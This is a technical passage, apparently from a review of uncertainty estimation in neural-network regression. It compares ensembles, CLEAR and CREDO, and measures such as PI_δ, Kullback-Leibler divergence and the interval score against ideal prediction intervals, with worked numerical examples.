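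The cooperative method's advantage was less consistent against whole methods trained in the usual way. Its noise estimate was about as good as that of a single network trained with the β-weighted loss, though that network gives no epistemic variance. Joint training of a Bayesian network or an ensemble did worse on both the mean and the noise. On the photographs with known spreads of guessed ages, the cooperative method's distance from the true noise was 13.5, compared with 20.4 for joint training of the same Bayesian network. But its intervals had only 55% coverage, against a target of 95%.

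Training the mean and variance in turn prevents a large variance from interfering with the first fit of the mean. But step 2 still includes any remaining error in the mean in its noise estimate, because the squared residuals average σ²(x) + [f(x) − μ(x)]². Yi and Bessa saw signs of this on image datasets whose test images differed from the training images. They expected only the epistemic estimate to rise, but the noise estimate rose too.

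### Errors that every member shares

An error shared by all members does not add to the spread of their predictions, so the epistemic variance does not include it. Suppose that in the three-member example the true mean is 2.6 and the true noise variance is 0.75. The ensemble mean of 2.1 is off by 0.5, more than twice the epistemic standard deviation of 0.216. The squared error of 0.25 is counted as noise, which raises the noise estimate from 0.75 to 1.0. The ideal interval runs from 0.90 to 4.30. The ensemble's interval, from 0.095 to 4.105, still contains 95.7% of outcomes, so its coverage does not show that the mean or the split between noise and epistemic variance is wrong.

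In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) focus mainly on shared error. They argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete because they omit bias, the gap between the true mean and the average prediction over all possible datasets and training runs. In a large network, a wrong model class may contribute little to this gap, but training on limited data requires regularization, which pulls all the ensemble members towards the same overly simple function.

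Their illustration uses

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

with a noise standard deviation of x². The true mean goes through more than seven full waves between x = 0 and x = 0.4, where the noise is slight and only about 18% of the training inputs fall. Beyond 0.4 the mean is simple and the noise is large. A deep ensemble smoothed over the waves. Its noise estimate was too high there and its epistemic estimate stayed low, the reverse of the truth.

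A better ensemble could have fitted those waves, but with one outcome per input, no formula based on disagreement is guaranteed to detect such errors. Jiménez and colleagues therefore advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data can show that the total error is large, but working out how much of it is bias still requires some assumption about the noise.

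*Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply about classification, proves that the spread of a calibrated model's predictions cannot represent bias, but still defends local trust in such models. It defines calibration by averaging over cases that receive the same prediction, whereas Jiménez and colleagues compare the model with the truth at each input. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so a model could be calibrated by the reply's definition and still be wrong at individual inputs.

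### Variation from a different dataset

Disagreement also misses some of the error that comes from having a limited sample. Suppose several researchers use least squares to fit a straight line to data from the same ten wheat plots, each starting from a different guess. They will all reach the same line, because the squared error has a single minimum. They don't disagree at all, even though ten other plots would have given a different slope.

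Sluijterman and colleagues write the variance of the ensemble's average prediction as

σ²_data + σ²_training / M

where the first term comes from the random outcomes in the dataset and the second from random starts and data order. Training more members on the same data shrinks only the second term. The usual epistemic variance estimates σ²_training without dividing by M, so it omits one source and overstates the other. In the three-member example σ²_training is 0.07. If σ²_data is 0.05, the average prediction has a variance of 0.05 + 0.07/3 = 0.073, and the usual estimate is close to it by luck. With 100 members and the same two variances, the correct value would be 0.051 but the usual estimate would still be about 0.07.

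To estimate the missing term, Sluijterman and colleagues save a copy of each network shortly before the end of training. They simulate new outcomes from its predicted means and variances, then repeat the last part of training on those outcomes. Starting from a nearly finished network keeps the retrained network close to the same solution, so its predictions change mainly because of the new outcomes. The average squared change estimates σ²_data. This takes much less computation than training several whole ensembles, but it assumes that the networks are right on average, so it does not address bias they share.

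Jiménez and colleagues measured the variation that ordinary ensembles miss by drawing 20 datasets from their test problem and training ten networks on each. The spread of a ten-member ensemble matched only the variation due to training and underestimated the total variation. Ensembles trained on bootstrap samples also underestimated the total.

Jain and Bates reached a more favourable conclusion in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (October 2025). They studied classification and measured ignorance by the mutual information between the outcome and the model's parameters. They proved that a bootstrap estimate of this quantity converges to the correct value as the sample grows, if the model class contains the truth. They divided the estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the random seed used in training. In their experiments, the part due to the seed was larger,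 and deep ensembles captured it.

The proof supports the bootstrap more strongly than it supports ensembles. It applies to parameters that exactly maximize the likelihood, and if training always reached a unique maximum, the random seed would make no difference. Experiments, rather than the proof, show that the seed matters in large networks, and this does not necessarily hold for smaller models, as the straight line shows. The proof also assumes that the model class is correct, which leaves out one source of bias.

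### How well ensembles separate the two parts

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared an ensemble of five networks against dropout and two other methods that randomize a network's weights. They trained on 1,000 samples of x sin(x), with noise that grows with x, for x between 0 and 10, and tested up to x = 15. Dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty within the training range. Beyond x = 10, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low with the ordinary Gaussian loss but rose, as it should, with β = 0.5 in the loss.

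They ranked ensembles best overall across regression and a second test on photographs of facial expressions. The regression evidence is a visual comparison of plots, and they also praised another method when it used the β-weighted loss. They criticized the ensemble because its noise estimate stayed constant beyond x = 10 while the true noise kept growing. This objection is weak because there was no data in that region to show whether the growth continued.

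*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) likewise found that ensembles separated the two parts best in classification, though not completely. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the epistemic estimate behaved independently of the noise, but the noise estimate still varied with the model's ignorance.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, interpret the 2022 regression plots differently. In their view, the ensemble trained with the ordinary loss had a noise estimate of about the right size and an epistemic estimate that rose and fell in roughly the right places but was far too small. If so, multiplying the epistemic estimate by a large constant would mostly fix the ensemble without retraining. They did not test this on the 2022 ensemble, but they built a general method on the idea.

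### CLEAR: weighting noise and ignorance separately

CLEAR builds its interval from a noise half-width and an epistemic half-width, with two weights:

f̂(x) ± γ₁ [noise half-width + λ × epistemic half-width]

Suppose the noise half-width is 2 everywhere and the epistemic half-width is 0.1 near the data and 0.4 in a gap. With λ = 1, the bracket is 2.1 near the data and 2.4 in the gap. Ordinary calibration multiplies both by the same number, so the intervals in the gap stay 14% wider than those near the data. With λ = 10, the bracket is 3 near the data and 6 in the gap, so the intervals in the gap are twice as wide.

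Azizi and colleagues choose the weights using data held out from training. For each of more than 4,000 values of λ between 0 and 100, they find the smallest γ₁ that gives 95% coverage. They then keep the λ with the lowest quantile loss, which penalizes both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. For the upper bound, an outcome that is d above the bound has a loss of 0.975d and one that is d below it has a loss of 0.025d, so the average loss is lowest when 97.5% of outcomes fall below the bound.

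Azizi and colleagues tested CLEAR on 17 real datasets, using quantile regression to estimate noise and models refitted to bootstrap samples to estimate model ignorance. On average, calibrated intervals based only on the refitted models were 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and those based only on quantile regression were 28.3% wider. Much of the 28.3% gap arose because CLEAR fits quantile regression to the residuals of a prediction model instead of the raw outcomes. Intervals based only on quantile regression of the residuals were 3% wider than CLEAR's, although their quantile loss was 9.4% higher. When the team instead used deep ensembles for model ignorance and a neural version of quantile regression for noise, CLEAR's intervals were 28.6% narrower than those from the ensembles alone and 13.4% narrower than those from the quantile method alone.

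In simulations with constant noise, the second weight helped where data were sparse. Intervals based on noise alone contained too few outcomes there, and intervals based on ignorance alone became too wide. CLEAR stayed close to the target throughout.

The weights themselves are harder to interpret. Azizi and colleagues also applied CLEAR to house prices in Ames, Iowa, and varied the number of input variables and the share of the training data:

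| Inputs and training data | γ₁ | λ | Epistemic part relative to noise part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, all data | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| All variables, all data | 0.13 | 14.45 | 7.7 |
| All variables, half the data | 0.09 | 17.97 | 14 |
| All variables, a fifth of the data | 0.01 | 100 | 250 |

The weights change in the right direction, since fewer variables mean more noise and fewer records mean more ignorance. But in the last row the noise part has almost vanished from the interval, even though withholding records cannot make house prices less noisy. The λ in that row is also the largest the search allowed. The weights are tuned to produce good intervals and do not measure how much of the uncertainty is ignorance. They also cannot correct an error that all ensemble members share, because the members then have no disagreement for a weight to scale.

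### CREDO: splitting the length of an interval

Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, divide the length of each interval instead of its variance. Their method draws many plausible versions of a model from an approximate posterior, and each version gives its own interval at the chosen input. An envelope then runs from a low quantile of the lower bounds to a high quantile of the upper bounds. Finally, conformal calibration moves both ends of every envelope by the same amount, t, which the researcher sets on held-out data to reach the target coverage. The length of the final interval is the sum of

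- the average length of the separate intervals, which Cabezas and colleagues count as noise
- the extra length of the envelope, which they count as ignorance
- 2t, the calibration adjustment, which can be negative if the envelope was too wide.

The three-member ensemble shows how this differs from the variance split. The members' own 95% intervals run from 0.04 to 3.96, from 0.25 to 4.55 and from 0.15 to 3.65, with an average length of 3.91. An envelope around all three runs from 0.04 to 4.55, a length of 4.51, so ignorance accounts for the extra 0.60. In the variance calculation, including the epistemic variance lengthened the interval by only 0.09. One reason is that lengths add directly, whereas variances add before the square root is taken. The envelope also widens when members disagree about the noise level, a kind of ignorance that the variance formula averages out.

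The better version of CREDO also measures how far an input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and trims fewer extreme bounds when those neighbours are distant. Cabezas and colleagues compared it with five other conformal methods on 12 datasets, with a target coverage of 90%. They used a score that penalizes wide intervals and missed outcomes, so lower is better. CREDO was best or statistically tied for best on 9 of the datasets. It scored 8.7 on wave-energy converter data, compared with 12.2 for the best rival. It did worse than the best rival on a power-plant dataset, scoring 17.7 against 15.3.

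CREDO's intervals also usually widened more for unusual inputs. On a concrete-strength dataset, they were 15% longer for outliers than for other inputs, while those from standard conformal quantile regression were 17% shorter. The share of length attributed to ignorance tended to be higher for outliers, clearly so in 6 of the 12 datasets. Part of this pattern is by design, because the method trims less where data are sparse. The true noise is unknown in all 12 datasets, so Cabezas and colleagues could not check whether the length they attribute to noise includes errors shared by every version of the model.

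## Computing the distance between estimated and ideal intervals

In a test problem with known mean and noise, a researcher can compare a model's interval with the ideal one at any input without collecting outcomes. Morales and Sheppard measure the distance between the two intervals as

PI_δ = average over x of [ |û(x) − u(x)| + |l̂(x) − l(x)| ]

where û(x) and l̂(x) are the model's upper and lower bounds, and u(x) and l(x) are the ideal ones. The calculation has four steps:

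1. Fix a set of test inputs, such as an evenly spaced grid over the whole input range.
2. Compute the ideal bounds at each input, which are f(x) ± 1.96σ(x) for Gaussian noise.
3. Compute the model's bounds at the same inputs and add the absolute errors of the two bounds.
4. Average the sums over the inputs.

Morales and Sheppard write the ideal bounds as f(x) ± 1.96ε_a(x), but they define ε_a(x) earlier as the random noise term. Taken literally, these bounds would change with every random draw. The formula should use the noise standard deviation σ(x) instead.

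The three-member ensemble in the previous section gave an interval of 0.095 to 4.105. If the true mean is 2.3 and the noise standard deviation is 1, the ideal interval is 2.3 ± 1.96, or 0.34 to 4.26. The lower bound is off by 0.245 and the upper bound by 0.155, which add up to a distance of 0.40 at this input.

This distance is also the total length that belongs to one interval but not the other. Only the model's interval covers 0.095 to 0.34, and only the ideal one covers 4.105 to 4.26. Statisticians call this length the volume of the symmetric difference, and *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* (2025) uses it to study whether estimated intervals converge to the ideal ones. The two measures agree only while the intervals overlap. If the model's interval had the ideal width but were centered ten noise standard deviations too high, the symmetric difference would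 be 7.84, the sum of the two widths, and PI_δ would be 20. Moving the interval further away would increase PI_δ but not the symmetric difference.

### Only the larger error counts

Let b be the centre error, which is the model's midpoint minus f(x), and let w be the width error, which is the model's half-width minus 1.96σ(x). The upper bound is then off by b + w and the lower bound by b − w. If |b| is larger than |w|, both of these have the same sign as b, and their sizes add up to 2|b|. If |w| is larger, they have opposite signs, and their sizes add up to 2|w|. So

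|b + w| + |b − w| = 2 max(|b|, |w|)

In the example, b = 2.1 − 2.3 = −0.2 and w = 2.005 − 1.96 = 0.045. The distance is 2 × 0.2 = 0.40, all of it from the centre error. With the same noise estimate, the distance would still be 0.40 if the estimated epistemic uncertainty were zero. It would rise only if the epistemic standard deviation exceeded 0.46, more than twice the estimated 0.216.

Two models' intervals can therefore be the same distance from ideal for different reasons. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the noise standard deviation is 1. The interval from −1.46 to 2.46 is the ideal interval shifted up by 0.5, while the interval from −1.46 to 1.46 is the ideal interval with 0.5 cut from each end. Both have a distance of 1.0, although the shifted interval contains 92% of outcomes and the narrow one 86%. Widening would correct the narrow interval, but correcting the shifted one requires a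 better estimate of the mean.

Reporting the averages of |b| and |w| alongside PI_δ shows which fault is larger. The signed average of w also shows whether the intervals are mostly too wide or too narrow, but positive and negative errors can cancel. For example, the Gaussian process described in an earlier section predicts the mean of the 7 sin(x) problem exactly but assumes constant noise, so its half-width is 3.74 everywhere. This is 2.14 too small at x = 0 and 3.32 too large at x = 3. Over inputs from −5 to 5, the signed average of w is only 0.44, while the average of |w| is 1.53 and PI_δ is 3.07.

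The averages of |b| and |w| do not determine PI_δ, because which error is larger may vary from input to input. Suppose one model has a centre error of 1 at half the inputs, a width error of 1 at the other half, and no other error. Its average |b| and average |w| are both 0.5, and its PI_δ is 2. A model with both errors equal to 0.5 at every input has the same averages but a PI_δ of 1.

### Choosing the inputs and the scale

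For their one-dimensional problems, Morales and Sheppard average over evenly spaced grids of 100, 300 and 500 inputs. For the simulated wheat field, they average over only six fertilizer rates the farmer could choose, from 0 to 150 pounds per acre, under the current season's conditions. The noise in this problem depends on rainfall, so the ideal interval changes from season to season, and the distance to it can change even if the model stays the same.

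The choice of test inputs also determines how much a gap in the training data affects PI_δ. If the distance is 3 inside the gap and 0.2 elsewhere, PI_δ is 0.48 when 10% of the test inputs fall in the gap and 0.23 when 1% do. An even grid is better for conclusions about the whole input range, and test inputs that follow the training distribution are better for conclusions about typical use. Reporting the distance separately inside and outside the gap is more informative than averaging it over either set of inputs.

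Grids become impractical with many input variables. Ten values for each of the 13 variables in Boston Housing would give ten trillion combinations, so a researcher has to sample points instead, which adds random error. In the example with 10% of points in the gap, a random sample of 50 points would estimate the PI_δ of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.12.

PI_δ is in the units of the outcome, so switching from tonnes to kilograms multiplies it by 1,000. Dividing by the mean ideal width, which is 3.92 times the average of σ(x) for Gaussian noise, removes the units and makes values comparable across problems. The ensemble example gives 0.40/3.92 = 0.10, so the larger of the two errors is a tenth of the ideal half-width.

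Morales and Sheppard retrained their models over 50 rounds of data collection and reported the area under the curve of PI_δ, without normalizing their scores. The last column below shows their own method's areas divided by 50 and by the mean ideal width.

| Problem | Area under the curve | Mean ideal width | Average PI_δ relative to ideal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos | 97.3 | 7.55 | 0.26 |
| hetero | 86.0 | 6.39 | 0.27 |
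| cosqr | 17.1 | 1.30 | 0.26 |

The area for cos is almost six times the area for cosqr, but relative to the ideal widths, the method did about equally well on all three problems. The ideal widths are correct only if the printed noise parameters are standard deviations. If the parameters for cos and cosqr are variances, the relative distances become 0.40 and 0.16, so the ambiguity in the printed definitions affects this comparison too.

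Dividing by the ideal width at each input before averaging gives enormous weight to inputs with little noise. In hetero, a distance of 0.4 is 3% of the ideal width at x = 0 and 48% at x = 3. The noise vanishes at x = π, and at the nearest grid point the same distance is about 17 times the ideal width.

### Measures that use the true distribution

Several other measures compare a model with the known truth but weight the errors differently. The table below applies four of them to faulty intervals that all have a PI_δ of 1.0. The true mean is 0, the noise standard deviation is 1, and each model predicts a Gaussian distribution whose 95% interval has the errors shown.

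| Fault | b | w | Squared bound error | Wasserstein distance | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ideal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.68 |
| Too high | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 5.29 |
| Too wide | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.045 | 5.10 |
| Too narrow | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.107 | 5.49 |
| Too high and too wide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.124 | 5.31 |
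| Too high and too narrow | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.332 | 6.89 |

Squaring the bound errors is the smallest change to PI_δ. Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024), in *Tube Loss*, use the sum of the squared errors of the two bounds, averaged over test points, to check intervals on synthetic data. At one input the sum is

(b + w)² + (b − w)² = 2b² + 2w²

so the smaller error always contributes. In the ensemble example the sum is 0.084, of which 5% comes from the width. Squaring also gives more weight to large errors. In the example of a gap with 10% of the test inputs, the gap accounts for 63% of PI_δ but, if all the errors are centre errors, for 96% of the squared measure.

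The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians, the version that Yi and Bessa use is

√(b² + (σ̂ − σ)²)

where σ̂ is the model's standard deviation. An error in σ̂ moves each bound by 1.96 times as much, so width errors count for less here than in an interval comparison.

Yi and Bessa put the model's noise estimate in place of σ̂ and leave out its epistemic variance. Their distance therefore reflects errors in both the mean and the noise estimate, but does not assess the full prediction interval. On the photographs with guessed ages, their method's distance of 13.5 may come largely from error in the mean, since its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 17.7.

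The Kullback-Leibler divergence also reflects the shape of the distribution. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the true density divided by the model's density. For Gaussians it equals

ln(σ̂/σ) + (σ² + b²)/(2σ̂²) − ½

Unlike the squared error and the Wasserstein distance, the divergence penalises intervals that are too narrow more than intervals that are too wide by the same amount. It also depends on the size of an error relative to the noise. When the width is correct, a centre error of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 if σ is 1 and 12.5 if σ is 0.1.

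*Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling* (Berry and Meger, 2023) estimates this divergence from samples of the two distributions and averages it over 50 random test inputs. The paper studies ensembles of normalizing flows, which are networks that reshape a simple distribution into a more complicated one. On the sine-or-cosine problem, where the outcomes form two clusters, the better flow ensemble reached a divergence of 0.14 after 100 rounds of data collection, compared with 1.49 for Monte Carlo dropout and 2.30 for a Gaussian process. PI_δ could miss this difference because it compares only the two outer bounds.

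Berry and Meger's results on the 7 sin(x) problem are harder to interpret. They judged from plots that every method captured the changing noise reasonably well, but the divergence stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 for the Gaussian process, dropout and an ensemble of Gaussian networks. If the predicted width were correct, the centre would have to be off by 1.7 noise standard deviations to produce a divergence of 1.4. The divergence may be high because the noise almost vanishes near x = π, where small absolute errors produce very large divergences.

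Morales and Sheppard object that the divergence does not compare methods consistently because each method estimates uncertainty differently. This objection is weak because the divergence depends only on the final distributions. A better reason to use PI_δ is that some networks, including theirs, output two bounds and no distribution.

For one family of conformal methods, *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that an expected Kullback-Leibler divergence limits the symmetric difference between the predicted region and the ideal one, so a small divergence guarantees a nearly ideal interval. An interval can also be nearly ideal when the divergence is large, as the two-cluster problem shows.

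### Measures that need only outcomes

On real data, a researcher has outcomes but no ideal interval. The interval score, which Winkler introduced in 1972, assesses an interval from l to u against a single outcome y:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y lies inside the interval. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so an outcome 0.1 outside it adds 4 to the score. Lower scores are better. *HybridFlow* (2025), a method for estimating both kinds of uncertainty, uses the score to combine coverage and width in one number.

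The true central interval has the lowest expected score. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that this is essentially the only symmetric score that has this property and does not change when the outcomes and bounds shift by the same amount. They also proved that, in practically relevant settings, no score has its lowest expected value at the true shortest interval. A researcher who chooses the shortest interval as the ideal for skewed noise therefore has no matching score to use on real data.

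For Gaussian noise, the ideal interval has an expected score of 4.68σ. When the bound errors are small, a model's expected score exceeds this minimum by about 1.17/σ times the sum of the squared bound errors. The interval score is thus an outcome-based counterpart of the squared measure, but detecting small errors with it takes a lot of data. The interval in the ensemble example has an expected score of 4.77, compared with 4.68 for the ideal one. The score for a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the difference would reach two standard errors only with roughly 10,000 outcomes. PI_δ measures the same errors exactly and does not require outcomes.

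Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2021) adapted the Wasserstein distance to real data in *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization*. They divide each prediction error by the model's standard deviation and measure how far the results are from a standard Gaussian distribution. Their measure keeps growing as calibration gets worse, whereas the usual calibration error, which counts how many outcomes fall into each of several bins, levels off. When a model's standard deviations go from 10 to 100 times too small, the calibration error with ten bins rises from 1.40 to 1.58, while the Wasserstein distance rises from about 7 to 79.

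However, this version pools all the inputs, so a model that ignores them can still score perfectly. Suppose f(x) has a Gaussian distribution over the inputs with standard deviation 1, and the noise standard deviation is also 1. A model that always predicts the overall mean, with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, has a Wasserstein distance of zero, but its PI_δ is about 2.1, more than half the ideal width.

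Measures based on outcomes also need a reference point, because even the true distribution usually has a score other than zero. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues got one by scoring the true distribution as well as their models on synthetic data. On a problem with constant noise and no gap in the training data, a deep ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of −0.88, compared with −0.90 for the true distribution, so the ensemble had little room to improve. On the problem with a gap, the ensemble scored 36.4 and the true distribution −1.59.

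## What the distance says about ignorance

Morales and Sheppard treat the distance as a measure of the model's ignorance. The ideal interval already accounts for all the noise, so they attribute any difference between it and the model's interval to what the model has not learned. On this reading, ignorance is as low as it can go when the distance is zero, and it increases with the distance.

The argument works well in simple cases. Suppose a researcher knows that wheat yields at some fertilizer rate have a noise standard deviation of 1 t/ha, estimates the mean yield by averaging n plots, and uses that estimate ± 1.96 t/ha as the interval. The width is correct, so the distance is 2|b|, where b is the error in the estimated mean. If b is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of |b| is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s, and the distance averages about 1.60s. Since s is 1/√n, the average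 distance is about 0.80 t/ha with four plots and 0.16 t/ha with a hundred.

Azizi and colleagues proved a more general result for CLEAR, their method of weighting noise and ignorance separately. If the underlying models converge to the true mean and the true quantiles of the noise as data accumulate, the epistemic part of the interval shrinks to zero and the bounds converge to the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each input. For Gaussian noise those quantiles are the ideal bounds, so the distance goes to zero. This convergence assumption fails at inputs where sampling never produces any data, as in Young's hidden-bit example, and for training methods whose target is a different interval.

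### The penalty for admitting ignorance

The plot-averaging researcher left s out of the interval, although a prediction interval should allow for it. With the noise standard deviation still equal to 1, an interval that includes s has a half-width of 1.96√(1 + s²), which exceeds the ideal half-width by

w = 1.96(√(1 + s²) − 1)

The distance is twice the larger of |b| and w. Its average over training sets is

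2[w(2Φ(w/s) − 1) + 2sφ(w/s)]

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability below a given value. The first term comes from training sets in which |b| is smaller than w, and the second from the rest. For s = 0.5, w is 0.231 and w/s is 0.463. The centre error is smaller than w 36% of the time, and the average distance is 2(0.231 × 0.356 + 0.358) = 0.88. Without the allowance for s it was 0.80.

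Coverage changes in the opposite direction. The difference between a new outcome and the interval's centre has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so an interval with half-width h contains the outcome with probability 2Φ(h/√(1 + s²)) − 1. For s = 0.5, the narrower interval has 92% coverage and the wider one has 95%.

| s | Interval allows for | Half-width | Average distance | Coverage | Expected interval score |
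|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | noise only | 1.96 | 0.80 | 92% | 5.36 |
| 0.5 | noise and ignorance | 2.19 | 0.88 | 95% | 5.23 |
| 2 | noise only | 1.96 | 3.19 | 62% | 22.7 |
| 2 | noise and ignorance | 4.38 | 5.28 | 95% | 10.5 |
| 10 | noise only | 1.96 | 16.0 | 15% | 252 |
| 10 | noise and ignorance | 19.7 | 36.1 | 95% | 47.0 |

In every pair, the interval with the correct coverage has the larger distance. This is because, when a model estimates the noise correctly, the distance is 2 max(|b|, w), which is never less than 2|b|, so widening the interval cannot reduce it. Squaring the bound errors would not help, because the same widening adds 2w² to the squared measure.

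The interval score, which needs only outcomes, favours the wider interval in each pair. The values for s = 10 come from an example that Azizi and colleagues use to show the same for the quantile loss. That loss equals the interval score multiplied by α/4, which is 0.0125 for a 95% interval. Buchweitz and colleagues had objected that this kind of loss gives biased estimates because it penalizes errors in the two directions unequally. Azizi and colleagues agree that the result is biased as an estimate of noise alone, but argue that it is the right estimate of total uncertainty. The distance is suited to judging estimates of noise alone, not total uncertainty, because its target is the interval that someone who knew f(x) would give. A model whose estimate of f(x) is uncertain should give a wider interval.

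Penalizing wide intervals would be appropriate if every model's interval were widened by the correct amount, because a wider interval would then indicate more ignorance. But when some intervals account for ignorance and others don't, the distance can rank the models in the wrong order. A model with s = 1.5 whose interval accounts for its ignorance has an average distance of 3.60, while a model with s = 2 whose interval doesn't has a better score, 3.19, despite its greater ignorance.

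Pearce and colleagues point out that a single network trained to output two bounds estimates only the noise. For example, a simple network trained at x = 1 to give an upper bound of 0.9 would give 1.8 at x = 2, with little basis. They therefore train several networks, average the bounds, and move each averaged bound outwards by 1.96 times its standard deviation across the networks. This adds the standard deviations of the noise and of the spread across networks directly, instead of adding their variances. If the noise standard deviation is 1, and both the centre error and the spread across networks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the half-width is 2.94. The coverage is then 99% and the average distance is 1.98, more than double that of the interval that ignores s. Some of that increase is justified, because the interval is too wide even for total uncertainty.

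Morales and Sheppard also want wide intervals where data are missing, so they set the initial weights of their interval network to produce them. The distance in those regions therefore depends partly on how wide the researcher made the initial intervals.

### Losses that aim at another interval

Unlimited data remove the penalty for admitting ignorance, because s goes to zero. They do not remove a gap that comes from the training loss itself. The quality-driven loss of Pearce and colleagues is a good example. For a batch of n outcomes it is

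W + λ × n/(α(1 − α)) × max(0, 1 − α − C)²

where C is the fraction of outcomes inside their intervals, W is the average width of the intervals that contain their outcomes, and λ sets the weight of the coverage term. Pearce and colleagues derived the coverage term by treating the number of outcomes inside their intervals as binomial and approximating it by a Gaussian. With 95% intervals, n = 100 and λ = 1, coverage of 90% adds 5.3 to the loss and coverage of 93% adds 0.84. Coverage of 95% or more adds nothing.

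Since C pools all the outcomes, the network can lower its loss by giving up coverage at some inputs and gaining it at others. The earlier example of two equally common inputs, with noise standard deviations of 1 and 3, shows how. At the ideal bounds, the density of outcomes is 0.058 at the quieter input and 0.019 at the noisier one, so a little extra width adds three times as much coverage at the quieter input. The trade stops being worthwhile when the densities at the bounds are equal:

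φ(h₁) = φ(h₂/3)/3

where h₁ and h₂ are the half-widths. Taking logarithms gives h₁² − (h₂/3)² = 2 ln 3 = 2.20. Together with the condition that coverage averages 95%, this gives the half-widths in that example, 2.30 and 5.28. The average distance of 0.94, which does not come from ignorance, combines 0.68 at the quieter input with 1.2 at the noisier one. With correct widths, a centre error would need a standard deviation of 0.59 at both inputs to produce the same average.

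The size of the gap depends on how much the noise varies:

| Noise SD at the two inputs | Half-widths with the smallest mean width | Coverage at each | Saving in mean width | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.96 and 1.96 | 95% and 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.16 and 3.63 | 97% and 93% | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.30 and 5.28 | 98% and 92% | 3.3% | 0.94 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.48 and 8.56 | 99% and 91% | 6.1% | 1.76 |

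With constant Gaussian noise, the two targets are the same, and the distance can go to zero. With heteroscedastic noise, a small reduction in width produces a much larger distance. In the third row, the reduction is 3.3%, but the distance is 12% of the mean ideal width.

These figures are for the average width of all intervals. The quality-driven loss averages only over intervals that contain their outcomes, which changes its optimum slightly. If the coverage term is strong enough to hold coverage at 95%, the half-widths for noise of 1 and 3 become about 2.34 and 5.24, and the average distance rises to 1.01.

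Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, studied how to minimize expected width while meeting a required overall coverage. They proved that for many classes of models, including many neural networks and regression trees, the excess over the smallest achievable width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. To keep the true coverage from falling below the required level, the training target must be set slightly higher, by a margin that also shrinks as n grows. More data therefore bring such a model close to the intervals that are narrowest on average, not to the ideal ones. They chose overall coverage because it is easier to measure and achieve than coverage at each input, and for some purposes it may be all that a user needs.

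The difference can be large. In one example from Azizi and colleagues, two common inputs have noise standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a third, which makes up a nineteenth of the data, has a standard deviation of 11. The target is 90% coverage overall. The narrowest solution covers 97% and 93% of outcomes at the common inputs and none at the third, where the interval has zero width. The mean width falls from 6.58 for the ideal intervals to 5.49. Even if the collapsed interval sits on the true mean, the average distance from the ideal 90% intervals is 2.7. The collapsed interval could sit anywhere else without changing the width or the coverage, so the distance has no upper limit.

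A loss designed to produce the shortest interval creates a similar problem when the noise is skewed. Anand and colleagues built a loss with a setting, r, that slides the interval up or down while keeping about the same coverage. On data with strongly skewed noise and a coverage target of 80%, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.1 made the intervals about 22% narrower on average. The data and model type were the same at both settings, but the intervals had different bounds, so they could not both match a single ideal interval.

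A researcher who cares about average width would count these intervals as improvements. Pearce and colleagues judged methods by coverage and average width on ten benchmark datasets and reported intervals that were 11.6% narrower on average than those of a Gaussian deep ensemble. If any of that reduction came from moving coverage between inputs, a test against the ideal interval would count that part as ignorance.

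### Luck and random training

A small distance can also occur by chance. For the interval that allows only for noise, with s = 0.5, the distance at a given input falls below 0.1 in 8% of training sets and exceeds 1.6 in 11%, although the model's ignorance, measured by s, is the same in all of them. Averaging over the input range reduces this variation, but by less than the number of grid points suggests, because a model that predicts too high a value at one input usually does so at neighbouring inputs. If the range contains only about five regions with independent errors, the standard deviation of the average distance is still 0.27, a third of its mean.

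If a model reports any ignorance, its distance is at least 2w, or 0.46 for s = 0.5, even if its centre happens to be exactly right. When the noise estimate is correct, only a model that reports no ignorance can reach a distance of zero.

Networks also vary because their initial weights are random. Pearce and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data with a gap in the middle, changing only the initial weights, and the networks' bounds disagreed more in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Jiménez and colleagues note that the variation due to random training remains even with infinite data. If its standard deviation were 0.1 in that limit, the distance of a single network with the correct interval width would level off at an average of 0.16. This counts as ignorance under the definition used here, but it is reduced by averaging several networks rather than by collecting more data.

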